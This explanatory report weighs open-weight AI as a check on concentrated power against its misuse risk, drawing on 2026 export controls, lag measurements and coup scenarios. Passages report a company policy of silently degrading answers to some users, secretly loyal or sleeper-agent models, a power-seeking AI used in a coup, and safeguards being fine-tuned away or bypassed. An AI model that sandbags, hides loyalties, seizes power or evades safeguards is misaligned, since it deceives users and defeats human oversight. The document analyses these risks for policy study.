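# Open-weight AI as a hedge against concentrated power, and its cost in misuse

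## What are open weights, and what is the disagreement about?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them, refuse their requests or cut off their access. Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether developers should publish their most capable systems. If only a few organizations control powerful AI, a company or a government could gain power that nobody else can check, but making it available to everyone also makes it available to criminals and hostile states.

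### Weights and the steps of release

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types in. During training, the developer's computers process enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the output. Training accounts for most of the expense. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) puts the computing cost for Meta's Llama 2 family at around $6 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, cites costs of hundreds of millions for today's leading models. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without paying for that training. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training briefly on new examples until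 the model's behavior changes.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven degrees of release. Nobody outside Google could interact with its Flamingo model. Midjourney's users work through the company's own application, while Anthropic lets outside software send requests to Claude 4 through an API, a programming interface. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 for their own needs. In all four cases, the weights stay private. With Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, outsiders can download the weights. The BigScience project also released training data and code when it published BLOOM, but it restricted how people may use them. A fully open release provides the same materials without those restrictions.

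People often call all downloadable models "open source", but the term overstates what users receive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the data recipe that the definition requires. Users can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so they depend on someone else to make the next one.

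A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes availability from access. It estimates that running DeepSeek's v3 model locally takes eight specialized chips costing a total of about $256,000, not including the servers. Much smaller models derived from DeepSeek's work can run on a personal computer.

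### What a developer gives up

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can limit how many requests each customer sends. It can also apply safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm: refusals, monitoring of requests, account bans and, as a last resort, withdrawal of the model.

Publishing the weights ends most of this. A copy on somebody's own computer sends nothing back to the developer. Companies that rent out open models know which ones they are running, so Kapoor and colleagues think a developer might arrange some monitoring with them, but that leaves out anyone who runs the model privately. When a flaw turns up in a closed model, the provider fixes it for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products that stay on the old version keep the flaw. Hosting sites such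 as Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove the copies already in circulation.

Training builds refusals into the weights, so a released model still has them, but a determined user can fine-tune them away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users sometimes weaken refusals by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. License terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a license that forbade it.

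Someone who downloads a model can keep using their copy even if the developer raises its prices or changes its policies. This irreversibility alarms critics of open release, but it is a large part of what supporters want. Users can also run the model on their own computers, which keeps confidential data in-house, and make it behave in ways its developer would not have chosen. Kapoor and colleagues count this last ability as a real transfer of decision-making power, since the developer of a closed model alone decides what behavior is acceptable.

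Diffusion, the spread of a capability to many independent holders, can happen through theft, copying and independent development even when developers keep weights private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Marginal risk and the balance of attack and defense

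Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a new shop selling kitchen knives adds almost no danger in a town where every supermarket sells them. A related term, uplift, is how much more a single user can do with a model than with the other tools available. If the user could find the model's instructions through a web search, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the instructions look.

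Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then assesses the risk and the defenses as they would be without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions made. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined were incomplete by this standard. As a result, none of the six, taken alone, showed an increased risk from open models, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

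They worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people can fine-tune open image models on a particular victim and run them on a laptop, and no good defense was in sight. Both judgments date from early 2024, and the one on vulnerabilities assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved.

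One weakness of the method grows over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of acceptable steps can therefore add up to an unacceptable total. If ten releases each raise a risk by a tenth, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework cannot determine whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot capture dangers nobody has thought of.

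The offense-defense balance compares the harm attackers do with a given capability to the harm defenders prevent with it. Suppose a locksmith discovers that a bent hairpin opens a common make of door lock, and tells the newspaper. Burglars can use the news that night, and householders can use it to protect themselves by changing their locks. If a new lock is cheap and takes ten minutes to fit, publication may well prevent more burglaries than it causes, but if every replacement means a month's wait for a carpenter, it causes more than it prevents. If the locksmith had told the householders a month before telling the newspaper, they would have had a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use a capability before everyone else gets it.

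### Four end states, two claims

Marginal risk and the offense-defense balance both measure harm, but the argument about open weights is also about power. To assess that part, it helps to ask who will hold control once AI can do much of the work that economic and military strength depends on.

| End state | Who holds control | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | A few people, one firm or one state, whom others cannot check | A government that alone commands the best AI and no longer needs its citizens' consent |
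| Balanced power | Many actors with comparable capability, under institutions that still settle their disputes | Rival firms and states with similar systems, all still answerable to courts and treaties |
| Unmanaged multipolarity | Many actors with dangerous capability, and no one able to prevent attacks or escalation | Dozens of groups able to cripple a power grid, with no authority able to stop the next one |
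| AI control | AI systems, which make the decisions that matter in place of people | Automated companies and armies that their nominal owners can no longer overrule |

Balanced power and unmanaged multipolarity can start from the same number of capable actors. The difference is whether anybody can still enforce a rule. (AI safety researchers also use "AI control" for techniques that keep untrusted AI systems in check, which is nearly the opposite of the end state in the table.)

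Supporters of open weights as a hedge argue that publishing capable weights keeps any company or government from gaining decisive power over everyone else. If anyone can have their own copy of a model close to the best, no provider can cut off a country, a competitor or a political opponent, and no one can dictate what everyone's AI will and will not say. Citizens and small states would own their tools instead of renting them on terms the owner can change.

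Opponents argue that publishing weights permanently arms attackers, because nobody can take the weights back. They say it also allows rogue deployment, in which an AI system runs outside the effective control of any responsible person or body. They also argue that it spreads dangerous capabilities among so many holders that no one can control the outcome, whatever most of them intend.

Supporters of open weights as a hedge fear concentrated control, while opponents fear unmanaged multipolarity and control by AI. Not everyone fits neatly on one side. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University quotes the writer David Evan Harris, who wants no single gatekeeper for AI but thinks that what he calls unsecured AI poses a risk nobody can yet contain. CSET also notes that some people who favor opening today's models would oppose opening more capable ones.

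### An older dilemma

The argument is older than today's open-weight models. Krakovna (2016) reviewed a year of discussion about how open AI research should be in *Clopen AI*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, and called the fear of concentrating power over artificial general intelligence justified. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, had made the hedge claim in 2015, when he said the best defense was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI."

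The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted that line in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017, circulated as a technical report in 2016) and then asked what other effects openness would have. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question. He was thinking mainly of openness in source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He considered how it would affect the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get those who command it to use it for the common good.

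He reasons that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. One developer is then less likely to get far enough ahead to monopolize the benefits, but the leader also loses the option of pausing. Suppose a safety method takes six months of extra work once the rest of the system functions. A developer two years ahead can do that work and keep its lead, but one whose rivals are only weeks behind may lose it. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the safety method. Developers would be under the same pressure to skip a method that made the system a hundred times slower.

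Bostrom also distinguished a small group capturing the future from a singleton, his word for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could in principle reflect the wishes of very many people. Openness makes both outcomes less likely, and he thought that preventing a singleton might be catastrophic. His example was a cheap engineered microbe against which protection is prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors could make the microbe, he expected one of them to release it eventually, perhaps by accident or in the course of blackmail. He tentatively concluded that the net political effect of a closer race would be negative in terms of existential risk.

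Developers could publish model weights while models are weak and stop when they become dangerous. Bostrom saw that early openness has few drawbacks, but that a developer free to stop whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share advanced AI. That promise was a main reason for wanting openness.

All of this is reasoning about incentives, with no data behind it. Unlike published ideas, published weights give the recipient a finished system, so it catches up at once without a training run. But they don't provide the means of building the next system, which may leave the leader more room than Bostrom's scenario allowed.

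### The releases so far

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smaller versions first, because it worried about misuse. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues take this to show that such restrictions are hard to enforce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the weights of a stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from the training. By its own figures, the published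 version solves 81% of the problems in one hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Amazon released Ergo, its first in-house open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) reports that the company kept back the training data and code and that closed models still lead. The frontier lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a capability that first appeared in a closed one, averaged about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mozilla cited in September 2026.

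## How could open weights keep power from concentrating?

Open weights could keep power from concentrating through five mechanisms, which protect different people against different threats. A hospital wants software that nobody can withdraw. A small company wants a supplier that can't triple its prices, and a dissident wants a tool that the police can't monitor. A parliament wants to keep the president from commanding AI that nobody else can match. Publishing weights could provide some of these protections without the others.

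### No one can switch users off

The developer of a closed model can cut users off, and a government with authority over the developer can force it to do so. A government order may also prevent the next open release, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

American technology companies had cut off foreign users before. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from the Trump administration. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

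In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9, and they were built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

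Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

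The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI in Beijing, which an order to an American company can't restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it also trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

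Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The legal basis for the order was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, so a careful customer would have concluded that this could not happen. Mayer Brown reports that one customer, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

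Many European politicians decided they needed models nobody could withdraw. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told reporters that Europe would face "digital colonization" without its own open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. The French AI and Digital Council said that putting the servers in France would not prevent a shutdown if an American company ran the service.

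Open weights would have only partly helped these users. A hospital with its own copy of a weaker model would have kept that model throughout June, but anyone who needed Fable 5 itself would still have lost it, because Anthropic had never published its weights. A user who has an open-weight model in reserve when they are cut off loses only the difference in capability between the best model and the best published one.

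The reserve also needs computers to run on, and Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The reserve will also go out of date unless someone keeps publishing new weights. The Decoder reported that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on commercial companies to do so and said Europe needs several providers of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build models to compete with Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data center investments, backed by credible trade threats.

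### Rival suppliers limit prices and terms

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can usually offer that model to customers. If one company raises its price, customers can move to another and keep the same model. Open models also limit what closed developers can charge, because a customer will pay extra for a better model only up to what the improvement is worth. Suppose an open model processes a batch of documents for $1, and a closed one makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $4 in corrections. The closed developer can charge up to $5 before the customer does better by switching. If the open model falls further behind, so that the closed one saves $20, the limit rises to $21.

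Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) makes this argument to American policymakers. It says that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that open weights create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and software firms as well as model developers. It also asks policymakers not to restrict distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation matters for prices because it lets cheaper developers catch up. The French AI and Digital Council thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly used it to close much of their gap with American ones.

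The companies that signed the letter stand to gain from what it recommends. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider adoption would raise sales for companies like it. Meta and Mistral publish models of their own. Box, Perplexity and ServiceNow build products on top of AI models, so cheaper models cut their costs. The letter came out a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were talking about a crackdown on Chinese AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, are not among the 25 names on Nvidia's copy. They have the opposite interest, and the French AI and Digital Council argues that warnings about catastrophic risk help such companies justify keeping the technology and its revenue to themselves. These interests don't show which side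 is right about power, but they explain why the letter has much more on competition and sovereignty than on who should hold dangerous capabilities.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests American businesses send through APIs. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the letter. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) gives figures from Mozilla, which also signed and where Krikorian is chief technology officer. By those figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money, so closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks or better service, but open models clearly have not pulled closed prices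 down to their own level.

Krikorian also thinks power is moving from the model to the software companies build around it. That software controls what the model can see, remember and do, and the same open model can end up in a telephone scam or a nurse's advice line. If one supplier owns the software and all the data it has stored about a customer, the customer can't easily leave, even when many models are available. He compares this to farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software inside. He advises developers to store their data in portable formats and keep a second model ready for use.

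### Opponents of a power grab hold comparable tools

If only one group had an AI system that could plan, persuade and hack better than any human expert, that group could find weaknesses in a country's laws, elections and computer networks faster than anyone could repair them. Opponents who could download a comparable model could look for the same weaknesses and prepare.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He thought that strict controls on who may develop powerful models would give a few companies and governments full access and everyone else a limited product, and that this gap would matter more as AI became more powerful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more selective about which technologies to support. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) and *d/acc: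 one year later* (2025), he wants to speed up those that favor defense and work without a central authority. Some open-weight models would meet both conditions, but one that helped attackers more than defenders would fail the first.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, gives the most detailed account of what such a group might do. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A coup usually succeeds only if enough soldiers join in or stand aside. AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The report considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, which was far beyond what AI could do when the report was written.

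"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier. A few people might have exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for seizing power. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys them alone. Or someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, might train a system to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. If the company then uses that system to build its next models, the system can pass on its hidden loyalty, and the government may eventually buy those models for its army.

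Davidson and colleagues say that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over, because others could keep it in check. This argument supports wide access as a remedy for exclusive access. The other entries in this table are inferences from how they describe each route.

| Route to power | What wide access would change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
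| A few people have exclusive access to the most powerful AI | Rivals could plan and persuade with similar skill | The group may still own far more computing power |
| Someone hacks an army's automated weapons | Defenders could find the same flaws first | The army has to fix them in time |
| Someone secretly builds a private robot army | Investigators would get better help in spotting it | Weights don't supply factories or robots |
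| An elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power | Courts, parties and journalists could match the leader's legal and strategic advice | The leader still controls the police and the budget |
| AI soldiers openly obey one leader | Almost nothing | The leader already commands the weapons |
| AI systems have a hidden loyalty | Outsiders could examine published models | The army may use models that nobody publishes |

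Open weights might make it easier for a leader to command an obedient army. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to put a ban on helping with coups in their government contracts and to build the ban into the technology, partly because a leader couldn't remove it alone. A government that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has signed no such contract, and it can fine-tune away any refusals the developer trained into the model.

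Two sides with the same weights would not be equally strong if one had more computing power, because that side could use more of it on each question and run more copies at once. Davidson and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 improved from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics competition when it had more computing time. They estimate that if AI matches the human brain's efficiency, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies by 2030, each doing the work of a person. An opposition party with the same weights and a rented server might run a handful.

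How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones could matter as much as computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the lag averages about four months, which is fairly modest at recent rates of progress. But Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully takes over AI research, software improvements alone will bring three years' worth of progress within four months. A four-month lag would then be like having only GPT-2 against an opponent with ChatGPT, which came out about three years later.

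Davidson and colleagues expect developers to withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public for safety reasons, so the models that matter most for a coup may never have open weights. They recommend that developers share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders and that armies buy from more than one supplier. A company could follow the first recommendation by giving access to legislators, judges and several government agencies without publishing any weights. They also list, without judging its plausibility, a scenario in which someone stages a coup by releasing the weights of a power-seeking AI system, which gains power on its own and then hands it over. These arguments rest on worked scenarios, since nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup.

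Some opponents of authoritarian governments already use open-weight models. In his *Journal of Democracy* essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, nobody else receives them. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian rule can't get. Gladstein has spent two years with the Human Rights Foundation helping activists use AI, and he describes tools they have made for the families of political prisoners and for communicating when the internet goes down.

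Gladstein's evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't measure how much the tools helped. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. Privacy doesn't require a model as good as the government's, so open models would still protect it even if they lagged too far behind to help against a coup. But people need somewhere to get the models, and much of the open-weight movement depends on Hugging Face, a hosting site that now belongs to a single company, Nvidia. Gladstein credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the purchase.

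### Outsiders can look for hidden behavior

People who use a closed model see only its answers. The developer can change the model or filter the answers at any time, and outsiders who test it have to rely on whatever access the developer gives them. With published weights, researchers can run the model on any input, as often as they can afford, and examine the calculations inside it. If they find that it behaves badly under certain conditions, others can repeat the test on an identical copy. Kostanyan, in his World Economic Forum article, complains that closed laboratories design the tests, grade their own work and publish the results.

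A dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a company can hide deliberate changes to a closed model's answers. Anthropic had a policy under which the model could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems, but dropped it after researchers objected. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepted that the company's leaders meant well but objected that they had assumed the decision was theirs to make. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's apology in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Sabotage AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said it had made the wrong tradeoff by choosing invisible safeguards, which it did because users can probe visible ones, so those take longer to make robust.

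Someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't face that risk, because no company stands between them and the model. A developer can still train a hidden behavior into the weights before publishing them. Davidson and colleagues cited experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. They thought deception by AI systems at the time was basic and easy to find, but expected more advanced AI to hide it much better.

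Auditors investigating a hidden loyalty in a model might need the training data as well as the weights, since the data could show how somebody planted it. Open-weight releases rarely include that data. Inspecting open models also can't reveal hidden loyalties in models that developers keep for themselves or sell only to governments, where they would do the most damage.

### People own what they depend on

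A business that adapts a closed model to its work must keep paying to use it, and may lose the adapted version if the developer withdraws the original. If it adapts an open-weight model, it keeps the result. The signatories of the Nvidia letter say that organizations can then own the value they create, including the knowledge they build up. Kostanyan describes the choice between closed and open models as one between renting AI and owning it.

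Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that who owns AI could affect how governments treat their citizens. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that depends on taxing its people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI companies produced most of the country's wealth and paid most of its taxes. Drago and Laine want to spread AI that makes people more productive, keeping them economically important and preserving their bargaining power.

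Open weights give people a useful tool but little bargaining power. If everyone can download the same model, nobody can charge much for having it. The income goes to whoever owns something scarcer, such as chips, private data or an established product. An accountant can use a free model to serve more clients, but her employer can use the same model to get by with fewer accountants. Whether she gains depends on whether the model makes her work more valuable or replaces it, which publishing the weights doesn't determine.

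Owning a copy of a model also does not give people the means to train the next one. Konwinski therefore rejects openness "at all costs" and asks for a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions would have enough computing power to work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Training a new version of a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and he concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

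## How much power do open weights spread in practice?

Open weights can spread power only if the published models come close to the best ones, the people who download them can afford to run them, and someone keeps publishing new models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier. It published the results as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI chose GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek's V4-Pro as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

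One test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for technically trained people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes). At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

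The other main test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was released.

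AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI gives this test less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The testers think they slightly underestimated the open models because they made no special effort to get the best out of them. The tests covered only hacking. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI did not predict that open models would repeat them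 on the same schedule.

On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers also asked it to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The strongest American models were able to run code of their own choosing for an average of 20 flaws, and K3 for none. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers of those companies get less than this.

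Several groups have also measured general ability. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI uses its own collection of tests, some of which it keeps private. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier CAISI assessment. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI also made a separate index for hacking, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

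| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the best | General | 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
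| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |

CAISI's most recent published assessment, on September 17, was of GLM-5.3. CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

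CAISI finds longer lags than Epoch AI does, and the choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test CAISI wrote. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and estimates that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make Epoch's four-month lag nearly eight months, close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts that may serve them badly.

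A lag in months also doesn't show how far the leader has advanced in that time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months old. Both scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but Fable 5 already had 60. The size of the gap also depends on the index. On the one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points in December and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 47 for K3.1 Pro and 65 for Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's main index.

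When Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*, adding that "the months are denser now" because models were improving faster. The later hacking results support the longer estimate, at least for that skill.

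### Who has the computers to run them?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, as when CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights need 2.8 terabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so holding the weights takes ten Rubin chips. It would take twenty of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, which has half as much memory. Each conversation needs some additional memory.

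Solaiman and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's V3 needs eight chips, at a cost that works out to $32,000 each. K3 is about 4.2 times as large as V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so it would need about 34 of these chips, costing about $1.1 million. Servers, electricity and staff cost extra. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality.

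The next table applies that price to three buyers. The budgets are illustrative round numbers. A "copy" is one set of chips that holds the whole model.

| Buyer | Spending on chips | Chips | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen group | $100,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Mid-sized state | $100 million | 3,125 | About 92 |
| Frontier laboratory | $10 billion | 312,500 | About 9,200 |

One copy can serve many users at once, so the state's 92 copies could do the work of far more than 92 people. The laboratory would still have a hundred times as many copies, even if its best model were no better than the one everyone can download.

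The citizen group could instead run a smaller model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which scores 20 on the index, compared with 47 for K3.1 Pro. Or it could rent K3 from a cloud company. Artificial Analysis put the average cost at $0.95 a task, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, so $100,000 would pay for about 105,000 tasks. But the group would have to trust the cloud company, which could read its requests or cut it off.

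Open models' low prices partly offset the shortage of chips. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other hosts, so actual costs may differ. The price advantage is smaller for the strongest open models. K3 costs $0.95 per task, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.06, though Fable 5 costs $2.75.

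Many countries have few chips of their own to run open-weight models on. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%. He also cites a survey that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52.

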